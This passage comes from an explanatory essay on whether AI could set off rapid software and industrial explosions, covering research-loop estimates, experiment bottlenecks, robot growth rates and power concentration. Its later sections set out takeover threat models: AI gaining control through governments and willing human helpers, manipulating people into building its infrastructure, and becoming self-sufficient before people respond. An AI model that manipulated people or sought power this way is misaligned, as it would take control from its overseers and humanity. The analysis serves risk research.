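where A is the quality of algorithms, θ a constant, φ the effect of past progress on new progress, and λ the gain from more research effort. If computing and cognitive work replace each other easily, an explosion requires φ + λ to exceed 1, which other research suggests is possible. If they replace each other poorly, φ alone has to exceed 1. In that case a constant number of human researchers could cause an explosion without any AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

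Whitfill and Wu's data can support opposite answers about whether computing can replace researchers. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies bought so much more of it that the share of spending on staff fell. This suggests an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, and any value above 1 means that computing can easily replace people. But the largest models also grew, so each experiment near their size became more expensive. When Whitfill and Wu account for this, the elasticity falls to about zero, which means that extra researchers add almost nothing without more large experiments.

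The study has only 27 yearly observations, and the computing figures are weak. Whitfill and Wu assume that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used nine times as much on experiments as on final training runs in 2024. A constant error in the assumed ratio would not change the result, but a shift in the actual ratio over the years could.

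Some algorithms also work well only in large models. Cunningham and colleagues cite research in which algorithms for the first stage of training improved 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the largest. If this is typical, new algorithms would yield smaller and smaller gains without bigger computers. But Cunningham and colleagues add that researchers may have looked for such algorithms because they expected more chips. With a fixed stock of chips, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that suit it.

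Forethought answers a similar worry about training data by noting that better software gets the same capability from less computing and less data. *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, an essay by Beren Millidge that Cunningham and colleagues cite, argues that much of the past gain came from better data, which may not always be so easy to find.

Ho and Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the debate rests on weaker data than most people realise. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies give research teams random amounts of staff and computing, then compare their progress. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much faster they could work with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both.

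### Whether the software loop sustains itself yet

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues made a rough calculation of whether the software loop can already sustain itself without more researchers or computing. The strength of the loop is the product of three terms:

- how much algorithms improve when research effort grows,
- how much research effort grows when AI becomes more capable,
- how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve.

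The loop sustains itself if the product exceeds 1. They set the first term to 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both grown about threefold a year. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI systems, and estimate the last term at 6.5. To sustain the loop, each extra point on the index would therefore have to raise research productivity by more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%.

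The actual gain seems to be smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Engineers at Anthropic said in a survey that AI had made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which gives the loop a strength of about 0.56. In the same model, a loop this strong would still eventually make progress 2.3 times as fast as growth in people and computing alone would (1 ÷ (1 − 0.56)).

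Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably overstated the gain, which would mean the loop is weaker. The engineers were also describing an early version of a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. But the effect in the newest models may be stronger than the average over 16 points.

The first term is even less certain. In one of the listed estimates, algorithms become ten times as efficient each year instead of three times. If research effort grew as before, the threshold would fall from 15% to about 7%, and the loop would already sustain itself. Faster growth in research effort would raise the threshold again, and OpenAI has reported that the share of its research computing that runs AI for coding rose a hundredfold within six months. The finding that the loop falls short therefore depends heavily on which estimates are used.

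Evidence on how well AI does research is mixed. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people in 64% of comparisons, up from 50% for 2025 models. When the evaluation group METR asked AI agents to speed up the training of a small language model, they found cheap improvements at first but almost none after a few thousand dollars of work per attempt. People kept finding improvements, at a cost of about $2,500 for each 1% increase in training speed.

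AI may also be good at improving only some parts of the process. If two training steps use equal amounts of computing and AI eliminates the computing needed for one, the total only halves. Such gains could produce a short burst of progress that ends when the other step becomes the bottleneck.

A burst like this would be hard to distinguish from the start of an intelligence explosion. According to *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), a self-improvement loop can start to amplify itself before anyone can see progress accelerate, and progress can also be fast without such a loop. Companies that share their improvements could together cross the threshold for self-amplification even if none of them would alone. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cannot settle whether hardware would stop the process, because it models only how AI replaces human researchers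 and leaves out the computing needed for training and experiments.

### Designs that need experiments

Even very capable AI would need time to turn its ideas into machines. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) criticises forecasts that go straight from automated AI research to nanotechnology and Dyson swarms a few years later. It argues that people have thought hard about how capable AI might become, but rarely about how difficult any particular technology would be to develop.

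It proposes that analysts first choose a technology, such as a probe that can copy itself in another star system, and define it precisely. They then state how many AI workers there are, how fast they think and what machines they control, and estimate how long the work would take or what it would need. For example, Epoch AI assumes workers that can do any remote job and each need one H100, a widely used AI chip. An H100 draws roughly a kilowatt with its supporting equipment, so 55 gigawatts could run about 55 million such workers, and all the electricity the world generates today could run about three billion.

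Analysts could ask whether a billion AIs at the level of the best human experts could develop nanotechnology in a few years, which would not require predicting how a superintelligence thinks. If they could, a billion smarter AIs could too. If not, analysts could debate which further abilities would make it possible.

Epoch AI knows of only one public example, Binder's solar power system. Binder estimates how fast a finished design could reproduce, but not how long AI workers would take to perfect it. The historical successes that Epoch AI cites have a similar gap. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky worked out in 1903 that liquid-fuel rockets could reach space, 41 years before one did, but he could not have calculated that date from his equation. Epoch AI acknowledges that it picked successes and that the failures might look much worse.

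Thought alone may not settle whether a design works, and then the time for tests limits how much faster thinking helps:

development time = thinking time ÷ speed-up + rounds of tests × time per round

Suppose a new machine takes six years of thinking and eight rounds of tests, where each round lasts six months and depends on the results of the one before. People would need ten years to develop it. AI that thinks a hundred times as fast would need about three weeks for the thinking but still four years for the tests. Speeding up the thinking another hundredfold would save less than three more weeks, whereas better predictions that halved the number of rounds would save two years.

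Some tests are hard to shorten. The catalyst in Binder's battery, for example, has to last a year. Researchers could heat it to age it faster, but they would need to know that heat causes the same kind of failure as a year of normal use. A builder could instead install the batteries before the test ended and replace any that failed. That would be reasonable for a battery but much less so for a machine that copies itself.

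More laboratories would shorten the wait for tests that can run at the same time. But building laboratories requires industrial capacity, so Davidson and Hadshar expect that some technologies may not advance faster until the industrial explosion is under way.

### When industry would set the pace

Davidson and colleagues describe three scenarios they find fairly plausible. In one, software and chip design are too weak to accelerate progress on their own, so AI speeds up only as robots build more chip factories. In another, software improves about a thousandfold in a burst, then slows until industry catches up. In the fastest, software improves at least a millionfold within months and also finds ways to build chip factories sooner.

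We cannot tell which of these is right from how long power stations take to build. In an economy that doubled every year, power would double once in the year that Forethought allows for a 100,000-fold gain from software, which is almost 17 doublings. If Forethought's more optimistic assumptions about experiments are correct, that gain could come before most of the new power stations opened.

If experiments need more hardware, AI would depend on industrial growth long before industry reached the Earth's physical limits. AI computing capacity now doubles every seven months, partly because it uses a growing share of the world's money, chips and electricity. Once that share can't grow any further, even an economy that doubled every year would only double the power available for computing each year. Unless chips also improved quickly, computing capacity would grow more slowly during an industrial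 explosion than it does today.

For the first year or so after a sudden leap in software, AI would also have to rely mostly on machines that people had already built. It could still use existing factories and laboratories better, and direct people to build new ones.

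## What the limits mean for a rapid takeover

An AI that relies on machines people have built also relies on the people who run them. This dependence is the basis of an argument against a sudden *takeover*, in which AI systems gain lasting control over humanity against its will. The argument has three premises:

1. AI systems cannot take over until there is an industry that runs without people.
2. Such an industry takes years to build.
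3. In those years, people will notice the danger and respond.

The conclusion follows only if all three are true. Physical limits mainly affect how many years the industry would take to build, so they cannot support the whole argument.

### Taking power and surviving without people

Ajeya Cotra of METR calls an industry of this kind self-sufficient AI. Planned Obsolescence, the newsletter she edits, defines it as a population of AI systems that could keep making copies of itself if every human suddenly died. To avoid shutting down, the systems would have to repair the power grid, the chips and the buildings that house them. To keep growing, they would also have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, print chips on them, and build new data centres and power stations.

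AI systems that aim to survive would have to become self-sufficient before killing everyone, because otherwise they would soon stop working. But a takeover need not kill anyone, and Cotra finds it plausible that AI systems could gain firm control of the world while still relying on people for essential physical work.

Human rulers have always depended on others in this way, so dependence on workers does not rule out control. Farmers and electricians could bring down a dictator if they all stopped work at once, but someone who stops alone risks punishment and changes nothing. An AI might similarly gain power through existing governments, companies and infrastructure, with the help of people who expected to benefit, before it had its own robots. The comparison is much weaker evidence about whether an AI could gain control in the first place, since dictators usually start with soldiers and police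 who already obey them.

Survival also takes less industry than growth. In the Meta cluster that Forethought used for its estimate of repairs in orbit, about 9% of chips failed each year. At that rate, 39% would still work after ten years without replacements. An AI that could keep its electricity and cooling running might therefore survive for years without mines or chip factories. It could also make its software more efficient, so that the remaining chips could run more copies of the AI. Repairing the power supply would be more urgent than replacing chips, because storms and wear damage it constantly.

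Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* about how soon AI could do without people. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Lee, a journalist who has written about self-driving cars and delivery robots, gives a median estimate of 50 years, with less than a 10% chance in the next 20 and a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

Cotra guesses that it takes tens of millions of people to sustain today's AI systems. If that number fell to a few thousand, she argues, a small group of willing or coerced helpers could keep an AI going after a takeover. Lee doubts it will fall so far, because the jobs robots cannot do are scattered around the world. If a mine in Chile needs a person for 1% of the work, somebody has to be at that mine. But he accepts that AI could in theory direct a whole society of people through cameras and earpieces,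 a decade or more before robots could replace them at a reasonable cost. He hopes people would refuse. On either view, AI could take control of an economy well before it could do without human workers.

### From five million robots to a billion

Factories had 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. Reaching a billion robots, 200 times as many, would take 7.6 doublings, or just over 60 years at 9% a year. Davidson and Hadshar note that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled about every two years when demand was high. At that pace, reaching a billion robots would take about 15 years.

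Counting from 5 million robots understates the number of doublings needed, because many industrial robots are arms bolted to a factory floor. Robots that could take over most human jobs are much rarer. Companies bought only about 7,000 humanoid robots for industrial and professional use in 2025, according to the Romanian news site DCNews (*Peste cinci milioane de roboți industriali lucrează deja*). Many of the buyers wanted them to produce training data for AI, not to do a job. Going from 7,000 robots to a billion takes 17 doublings.

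| Doubling time | From 5 million robots to a billion | From 7,000 humanoids to a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 6 years, as for the latest doubling of the world's robots | 46 years | 103 years |
| 1 year | 7.6 years | 17 years |
| 1 month | 7.6 months | 17 months |
| 3 days, as for some flies | 23 days | 7 weeks |

Doubling times are unlikely to stay constant. If the first doubling takes a year and experience halves the doubling time after every three doublings, 5 million robots become a billion in about five years. But the need to build the right mix of industries could slow early growth. Binder's model of the American economy has only about 20 million robots in the fourth year after full automation, whereas 5 million robots doubling every year would have become 80 million.

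A self-sufficient AI might need far fewer than a billion robots. Binder assumes that one robot can do the work of four people, so 5 to 25 million robots could replace 20 to 100 million workers. DCNews reports that Bank of America forecasts deliveries of 90,000 humanoid robots in 2026 and 1.2 million by 2030, so yearly deliveries would double about once a year. If that continued, total deliveries would pass 5 million in 2032 and 25 million in 2034. Growth at this rate would therefore supply enough robots within Cotra's ten years without an industrial explosion, provided that the robots last and can do the work.

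Lee doubts that they will. He thinks that robot hands are far from matching human touch and dexterity, and that it would take another 10 to 20 years to go from a prototype with human abilities to 100 million or a billion affordable robots. He also expects repairs to be a serious problem. Once production is steady,

robots in service = robots made per year × working life in years

so a factory system that makes 1.2 million robots a year can keep 6 million in service if each lasts five years. If each wears out after a week, it can keep only 23,000. Cotra thinks the main shortcoming of today's humanoids is their control software, which could improve much faster than their bodies.

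Lee's evidence comes partly from small delivery robots he saw on a university campus. They worked well and seemed to need no further breakthrough, but six years later they were still not widespread. He suspects maintenance costs and thin profits held them back. This is good evidence that a working machine can take a long time to spread when people do the same job cheaply, but weaker evidence about an economy in which AI systems design, repair and operate machines whose owners badly want more of them.

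Many jobs also depend on knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving only the machines and the textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI on these jobs because automating them is profitable, and that more capable AI could learn the rest by trial and error. An AI that had worked beside the experts for years would be much better prepared to replace them than one that had to take over suddenly, which again suggests that an early takeover would rely on human workers.

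Daniel Kokotajlo expects a much faster build-up. In an 80,000 Hours interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he describes superintelligent systems creating a robot economy within months by converting car factories, as governments converted factories in wartime. The world makes roughly 90 million motor vehicles a year. If converted factories made one robot in place of each vehicle, they would produce 25 million in a little over three months, but a billion would take 11 years if production did not grow. Converting the factories would take additional time and require suppliers to make huge numbers of small motors, gears and sensors. Even with the robots, the AI would still need to take over the mines, chip factories and power stations, and learn to run them.

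### Faster routes for a superintelligence

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that humanity would lose a conflict with a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person. They do not expect it to wait for a billion robots. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, part of the book's online supplement, says that such an AI, running on existing computers, could probably think at least 10,000 times faster than people. At that speed, it would do a century of human thinking in less than four days.

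Their main evidence that tiny factories are possible is algae. Algae contain ribosomes, which are molecular machines that can build a vast range of proteins from genetic instructions. An AI that could write better instructions, or design something better than a ribosome, might use similar machines to make things that no organism makes.

Yudkowsky and Soares also expect a deliberate designer to do much better than evolution. Evolution mostly works through small changes that are each useful on their own, so it rarely produces improvements that require several changes at once. For example, a nerve that controls a giraffe's throat runs down the neck and back up, because the same route was short in its fishlike ancestors. Proteins also hold their shape through forces much weaker than the bonds in diamond, which makes them easy for evolution to modify but limits their strength.

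These are good reasons to think that living things are not the best possible machines, but they are little help in estimating how long it would take to design better ones. Epoch AI calls biological growth rates weak evidence about AI, partly because people can argue endlessly over which organism is the right comparison. Algae also do not make computer chips, so an AI that used fast-growing cells to replace human workers would still have to get from those cells to something that could maintain its power supply and build its hardware.

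Sceptics answer that faster thinking does not shorten the physical tests that a new technology needs. *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, also from the book's supplement, suggests several ways to save time:

- *Simulation.* AI systems can sometimes learn to control a robot entirely in a simulated world.
- *Quicker tests.* More thought may reveal a faster experiment that is equally reliable.
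- *Parallel tests.* Many quick but unreliable experiments can together replace a slow one.
- *Combined tests.* One experiment can test many things at once if the AI can untangle the results.
- *Better equipment.* The AI can first build devices that run experiments faster.

Simulation and better equipment can both work, but they have limits. Robot simulations rely on well-understood mechanics, whereas the Nanofactory Collaboration's simulations of its diamond tool never led to a working tool. Better equipment must first be built and tested.

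The dispute is therefore mostly about how many successive rounds of tests a superintelligence would need. Eight rounds of six months, as in the earlier example, would take four years, whereas two rounds of one month would take two months. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a time much closer to two months, and sceptics expect one closer to four years. Neither side has measurements to settle this, because nobody has seen how many experiments a superintelligence would need. In its review of the book, Lawfare concludes that it leaves open whether a misaligned AI, one whose aims conflict with people's, would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

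Better designs could shorten the time an AI depends on people, and with it any protection that dependence gives them. In *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence would build a power station or plan an experiment faster without people. If so, it would have a practical reason to keep people working only until it could replace them.

### Whether people would object in time

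A billion robots, and the power stations and mines needed to supply them, would be hard to overlook, but people might welcome them. Davidson and Hadshar expect cheap physical labour to help end hunger and disease and to let everyone live as comfortably as only the richest do now. China already treats robots as a main driver of economic growth in its plan for 2026 to 2030, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026). A government that had promised voters prosperity would find it hard to close the factories delivering it.

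People also can't learn much about an AI's aims by watching industry grow. A steel mill looks the same from outside whether the AI that runs it serves the owners or plans to replace them. In *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, a misaligned AI becomes self-sufficient partly by manipulating people into providing the infrastructure it needs, as Planned Obsolescence recounts. The scenario is not evidence that this will happen, but it shows how everyone could see the factories being built without becoming alarmed, if they misjudged the AI's aims.

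How much time people have to respond depends on the doubling time. While they debate and act, industry grows by a factor of

2^(response time ÷ doubling time)

If a law takes two years to pass and enforce, an automated industry that doubles every year becomes four times as large in the meantime. If the industry doubles every month instead, 5 million robots become a billion in less than eight months, before the law takes effect. Slow growth also looks harmless for longer, because with yearly doublings there are still only 125 million robots three years before the total reaches a billion.

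The longer a country waits to respond, the more harm the response does. Early on, it can halt new robot factories and lose little. Once automated factories make most of its food, medicine and weapons, shutting them down could cause severe hardship, and fewer people would remember how to do the work. Years of construction therefore give useful warning only if people act near the start, when the evidence of danger is weakest.

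Cotra wants somebody to map the whole supply chain for AI and track how many people it still needs. That count would be a better warning sign than the number of robots, because it measures how much AI still depends on people. Lee would watch humanoid robots. He expects specialised machines to take over 95–99% of the work in many jobs and leave people the rest, so rapid automation with few humanoids would suggest to him that people were still essential. Cotra would worry about any kind of automation that spread through the supply chain. She also expects a period when nobody can tell whether AI could manage without the few remaining workers.

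Such a period might be short. Cotra doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay automation within the AI industry by more than a couple of years after AI became capable of it. This judgment applies to companies that already automate their own work as fast as they can. It is less convincing for mines and power grids, where permits and construction take longer.

### A state or a company in the lead

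Fast industrial growth could also concentrate power in one group of humans. Davidson and Hadshar warn that a nation that leads in AI and robotics could quickly gain a decisive economic and military advantage over the rest of the world. An economy that doubled every year would be 32 times as large after five years, while one that grew at 3.5% a year would be less than a fifth larger. The leader could then make far more drones, ships and missiles than any rival.

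The advantage would develop more slowly if Binder's model of the transition is right. Six years after full automation, the leader would have about four times its original energy supply, and a rival growing at 3.5% a year would have 1.2 times its original supply. If they started with equal supplies, the leader would then have about three times as much energy as the rival. The leader could still build up weapons sooner than this suggests, because its output of machinery would grow much faster than its energy supply.

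Even a large industrial lead might not be decisive. A country with far fewer factories could still deter an attack if it had nuclear weapons that the leading country could not destroy or intercept. It might also attack the leader's factories or data centres while it still had a chance of stopping the build-up. A fast industrial explosion would leave less time to negotiate before either side felt forced to act.

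The country with the best AI might not start with the most industry. China installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025 and the United States about 38,500, according to the International Federation of Robotics. That ninefold gap is just over three doublings, so if installations in both countries began to double every year, the United States would need a head start of about three years to catch up. Robots are only one kind of equipment, but the comparison suggests that a lead of a few months in AI might not outweigh a much larger industrial base.

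A company would start from a much smaller base than a country. If its automated factories initially produced 1% as much as the rest of the national economy, and their output doubled every year while the rest stood still, they would catch up after about six and a half years. The government could refuse permits or seize the factories at any time, but it might hesitate if it relied on the company's products to keep up with a foreign rival.

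The same rivalry could make it easier for an AI to take over. A state that feared falling behind would have a motive to put AI in charge of more factories and weapons, and to spend less time checking whether the AI could be trusted. Davidson and Hadshar expect that AI could overthrow humanity sooner if the industrial explosion were faster, since many routes to a takeover involve AI control of new physical infrastructure. An AI that gained control of the leading state's systems would also control the industry that gave the state its lead.

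### Why a Dyson swarm matters only later

A billion robots that each used a kilowatt would need one terawatt, about an eighteenth of the power humanity uses now. A complete Dyson swarm would supply trillions of times as much, so any group able to finish one would have far more industry than it needed to dominate the Earth long before the swarm was complete. A takeover would therefore be almost equally likely to succeed whether a swarm took eight years or several decades, and people would be no safer if a swarm were impossible.

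The swarm does affect how much the winner could gain. Suppose two groups start equally large swarms one year apart, both swarms double every year, and neither group interferes with the other. When the swarms together capture all the Sun's light, the first group has two-thirds of it. With a ten-year lead, it has 99.9%. A late starter could catch up only by growing faster or by taking collectors from the leader. Whoever controlled the Earth's industry when expansion into space began, whether people or AI systems, could therefore end up with nearly all the energy in the solar system.
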